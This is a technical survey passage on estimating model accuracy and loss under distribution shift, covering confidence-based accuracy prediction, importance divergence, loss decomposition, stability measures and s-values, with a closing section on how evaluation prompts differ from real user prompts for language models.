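| Difference of confidences, with regression | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.9 |

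The Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of a network's internal features, predicted accuracy as well as the difference of confidences did on new artificial corruptions, but worse than average confidence did on natural shifts. A distance can therefore predict accuracy well for shifts similar to those used to fit the regression and badly for others. The difference of confidences also depends to some extent on which shifts are used for fitting. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the regression to natural shifts instead, its error on the adversarial selection fell from 38.9 to 29.3 points, which is still too large to be useful.

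### Accuracy prediction in 2026

A later method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of validation examples below it equals the model's validation error rate. The predicted test error rate is the share of test examples below the same cut-off. A related method uses optimal transport to match the model's predicted probabilities with the label shares in the training data, and also applies a cut-off.

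*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAP, a method that combines the classifier's predictions with those of a second model, CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions. FRAP measures how well the classifier agrees with the combined prediction and applies a cut-off to the result. The paper compares FRAP with earlier methods on 18 groups of image test sets, using networks from different stages of training. The table gives the average error in percentage points over all the groups, and for two of them separately.

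| Method | All 18 | MNIST | Natural variants of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by a density ratio | 13.8 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
| Thresholded optimal transport | 6.7 | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 12.4 | 2.2 |

Reweighting uses the estimated shift most directly, but it was the worst of these six methods on average. It measures accuracy on validation examples weighted by the density ratio of the inputs, which assumes covariate shift.

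FRAP had the lowest average error, but simple confidence was far better on MNIST. Most of FRAP's advantage over average confidence seems to come from the cut-off. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, slightly below that of thresholded confidence. Treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an error of 10.3 points.

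An average error of 6.5 points is small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but too large to confirm that a model still meets a narrow target. Without test labels, all these methods can also miss a concept shift. In the example with the reversed link, the model's average confidence stays at 80 per cent after the reversal, while its accuracy falls from 80 to 20 per cent. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that research has mostly studied predictions of accuracy under strong assumptions about where the change originates. The paper considers a harder case, in which the population changes and data-quality problems occur at the same time.

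### Weighting the shift by the model's loss

Another approach is to define the size of the shift with a particular model in mind. In 2024, Zhao, Cao and colleagues, in *Revealing Distribution Discrepancy by Sampling Transfer in Unlabeled Data*, introduced importance divergence, or I-Div. It is

the average under P of |r(x)·v(x, y) − 1| × L,

where r is the density ratio of the inputs and v is the corresponding ratio for Y given X. If L were 1 everywhere, I-Div would be twice the total variation. It therefore gives little weight to changes among cases that the model already handles well.

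I-Div is an upper limit on the change in average loss, because the absolute value prevents increases and decreases from cancelling. In the medical scan example, the exact ratio gives an I-Div of 0.051 for the rise in blurred scans, close to the true change of 0.049. But it also gives 0.040 for the change of scanner, which doesn't affect the error rate. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting r to the model's internal features instead of the raw input. If the scanner doesn't affect those features, r is 1 everywhere and I-Div is zero.

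Zhao and colleagues have no test labels to estimate v from, so they choose a v that tightens a bound on the estimation error. Their formula for v depends only on the estimated r, so it cannot be used to detect a change in Y given X that leaves the inputs unchanged. They acknowledge that the estimate of v is imprecise.

One experiment measured how reliably I-Div distinguished other datasets from CIFAR-10, on which the network was trained. A score of 50 means no better than chance, and 100 means perfect separation.

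| Test data | Accuracy | I-Div | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, new images of the same classes | 73.4% | 43.4 | 92.9 |
| STL10, mostly the same classes | 63.0% | 37.2 | 90.4 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 17.0% | 100 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100, other classes | 2.2% | 94.6 | 90.2 |

Maximum mean discrepancy detected a shift in every dataset, while I-Div detected one only where the model's accuracy was very low. This distinction is coarse, because a classifier for ten kinds of object has no correct label for the house numbers in SVHN. Of the two datasets with familiar classes, STL10 had the lower I-Div score but also the lower accuracy. The scores also depend on the network's architecture, and the SVHN score fell from 100 to 74.5 with a different one.

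When Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the test images, I-Div rose as accuracy fell. On adversarial images, accuracy collapsed but I-Div hardly changed. The researchers consider the small change in I-Div reasonable because people can barely see the difference between the original and altered images. But a low value here would be misleading for someone deciding whether to trust the model's predictions.

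### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

With some test labels, one can measure the loss of accuracy directly and investigate its causes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use a method called DISDE to split the loss into three parts. The WhyShift percentages for concept shift come from this kind of split.

DISDE compares labels on a shared distribution of inputs, S, whose density is proportional to p·q/(p + q) and therefore concentrated where P and Q overlap. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss at input x when labels come from P, and R_Q(x) the same for Q. The total change in loss is the sum of

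1. the average of R_P under S minus its average under P,
2. the average of R_Q − R_P under S, and
3. the average of R_Q under Q minus its average under S.

Suppose half of a clinic's training patients are young and half are middle-aged, while half of its test patients are middle-aged and half are old. Only middle-aged patients occur in both, so S consists of them. In training, the model's error rate is 5 per cent for young patients and 15 per cent for middle-aged ones. In the test data, it is 20 per cent for middle-aged patients and 40 per cent for old ones. The overall error rate therefore rises by 20 points, from 10 to 30 per cent. Of that rise, 5 points come from a larger share of patients who were already hard to diagnose, 5 from a change in Y given X, and 10 from old patients, who were absent from the training data.

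Each part has a different remedy. Reweighting the training data can address the first. The second may require new labels or additional input variables, and the third requires data on the new kind of patient. Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts employment with 70 per cent accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61 per cent in Maryland. An analyst with enough labels from Maryland to evaluate the model, but not to train a new one, can use the split to decide what data to collect next.

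To average over S, DISDE trains a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. If the two samples are the same size, each training example gets a weight proportional to c(x), the predicted probability of "test", and each test example gets a weight proportional to 1 − c(x). These weights are more stable than density ratios because neither c(x) nor 1 − c(x) can exceed 1.

The second part describes only the inputs that P and Q share, so it may represent few test cases if the overlap is small. Cai and colleagues also warn that the division between the first and third parts can be somewhat arbitrary. The parts can have opposite signs, so the total loss can be small even when much has changed.

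### The smallest shift that does a stated harm

One can choose an unacceptable loss and calculate the smallest shift that would cause it, instead of choosing a radius and calculating the worst loss within it. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) measure this smallest shift by KL divergence and call it the system's stability. They argue that people can usually name a tolerable loss more easily than a plausible divergence.

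Let R be the loss and y the unacceptable average. The smallest KL divergence from P that raises the average of R to y is the maximum over λ of

λy − log E_P[exp(λR)].

This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound with T = λR. The smallest harmful shift multiplies the density at each point by exp(λR) and then rescales it to integrate to 1, which makes cases with high R more common. If R is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the stability is (y − μ)²/(2s²).

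If R is 1 for each error and 0 otherwise, the smallest shift that raises the error rate from 5 to 10 per cent is 0.021 nats for every model, so models with the same error rate have the same stability. Stability can distinguish between such models if R is the expected error for a given kind of input and only the mix of inputs may change. For example, a model with an error rate of 5 per cent for every group of patients has infinite stability, because no change in the mix can raise its overall error rate. Another model has an error rate of 1 per cent for nine tenths of patients and 41 per cent for the rest, which also averages 5 per cent. Its error rate reaches 10 per cent once the second group grows from 10 to 22.5 per cent of patients, a shift of 0.067 nats.

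If an analyst later measures an input shift of 0.03 nats, the second model's error rate must be below 10 per cent, provided the distribution of Y given X has not changed and the estimates are accurate. A shift of 1 nat would not prove that the error rate is above 10 per cent, because the mix of inputs may have changed in a way that does not raise it.

Stability can be estimated without test data by replacing the average under P with a sample average and searching for the best λ. For losses between 0 and 1, the error shrinks like 1/√n. If the loss has a heavier tail, estimates for extreme thresholds converge more slowly. For an exponential distribution and a threshold of four times the average loss, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this slowdown. If the threshold y exceeds every loss in the sample,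 the estimate is infinite, even though rare cases with higher losses may exist.

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler) applies the same idea to research findings. The s-value is exp(−KL), where KL is the smallest KL divergence that reduces an effect to zero, so a fragile finding has an s-value near 1. Suppose a treatment's benefit is normally distributed across 10,000 people, with an average of 0.1 standard deviations. The average is ten standard errors above zero, so chance is an implausible explanation. But a shift of only 0.005 nats would remove the effect, so the s-value is 0.995.

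They also calculate s-values for shifts in one variable, such as age, while the distribution of everything else given that variable stays the same. If the average benefit is positive at every age, no change in the age distribution can reverse the finding, and the s-value is 0. If the s-value for another variable is close to 1, researchers who want to apply the finding elsewhere should first collect data on that variable there.

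With a stability measure, the user judges whether a shift of the calculated size is likely, instead of choosing a radius. Past shifts can help with that judgement. Gupta and Rothenhäusler mention a library of reference values that Devaux and Egami built from survey datasets.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) calculates a model's highest average loss on any part of the data of a chosen size. In the last example, the second model's error rate is 41 per cent on the worst tenth of patients and 21 per cent on the worst fifth. The user still has to choose the size, as with δ in the search for a radius, but can restrict the search to one kind of change. For example, the paper varies how often doctors order a test while keeping the patient population fixed.

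### Language-model tests and real prompts

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained ten language models to predict their own accuracy, using five question datasets. How far a test question was from the training data determined whether a model's confidence followed its true accuracy or only the consistency of its answers. For a language model, P can be the distribution of prompts in an evaluation and Q the distribution of prompts that users send, but the paper tested only differences between sets of questions.

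One can also train a classifier to tell evaluation prompts from user prompts. If its balanced accuracy is 95 per cent, the total variation is at least 0.90, so the general limit allows almost any change in behaviour. The classifier may also rely on features that hardly affect the model's answers, such as spelling or layout. Testing whether the gap predicts a change in behaviour would require measuring both for many pairs of evaluations and real uses, as Guillory and colleagues did for images.

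Even a small shift can make a rare behaviour much more common. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 evaluation prompts. A total variation of 0.01 would allow this rate to rise to about one in 100. Even a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 would allow a rise of √(0.01 × 0.0001), or 0.001, enough to make harmful answers about eleven times as common.

If real prompts are available, one can measure the rate of harmful answers directly by running the model on a random sample of them and judging its answers. If none of 1,000 answers is harmful, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate is 0.3 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 prompts without a harmful answer.
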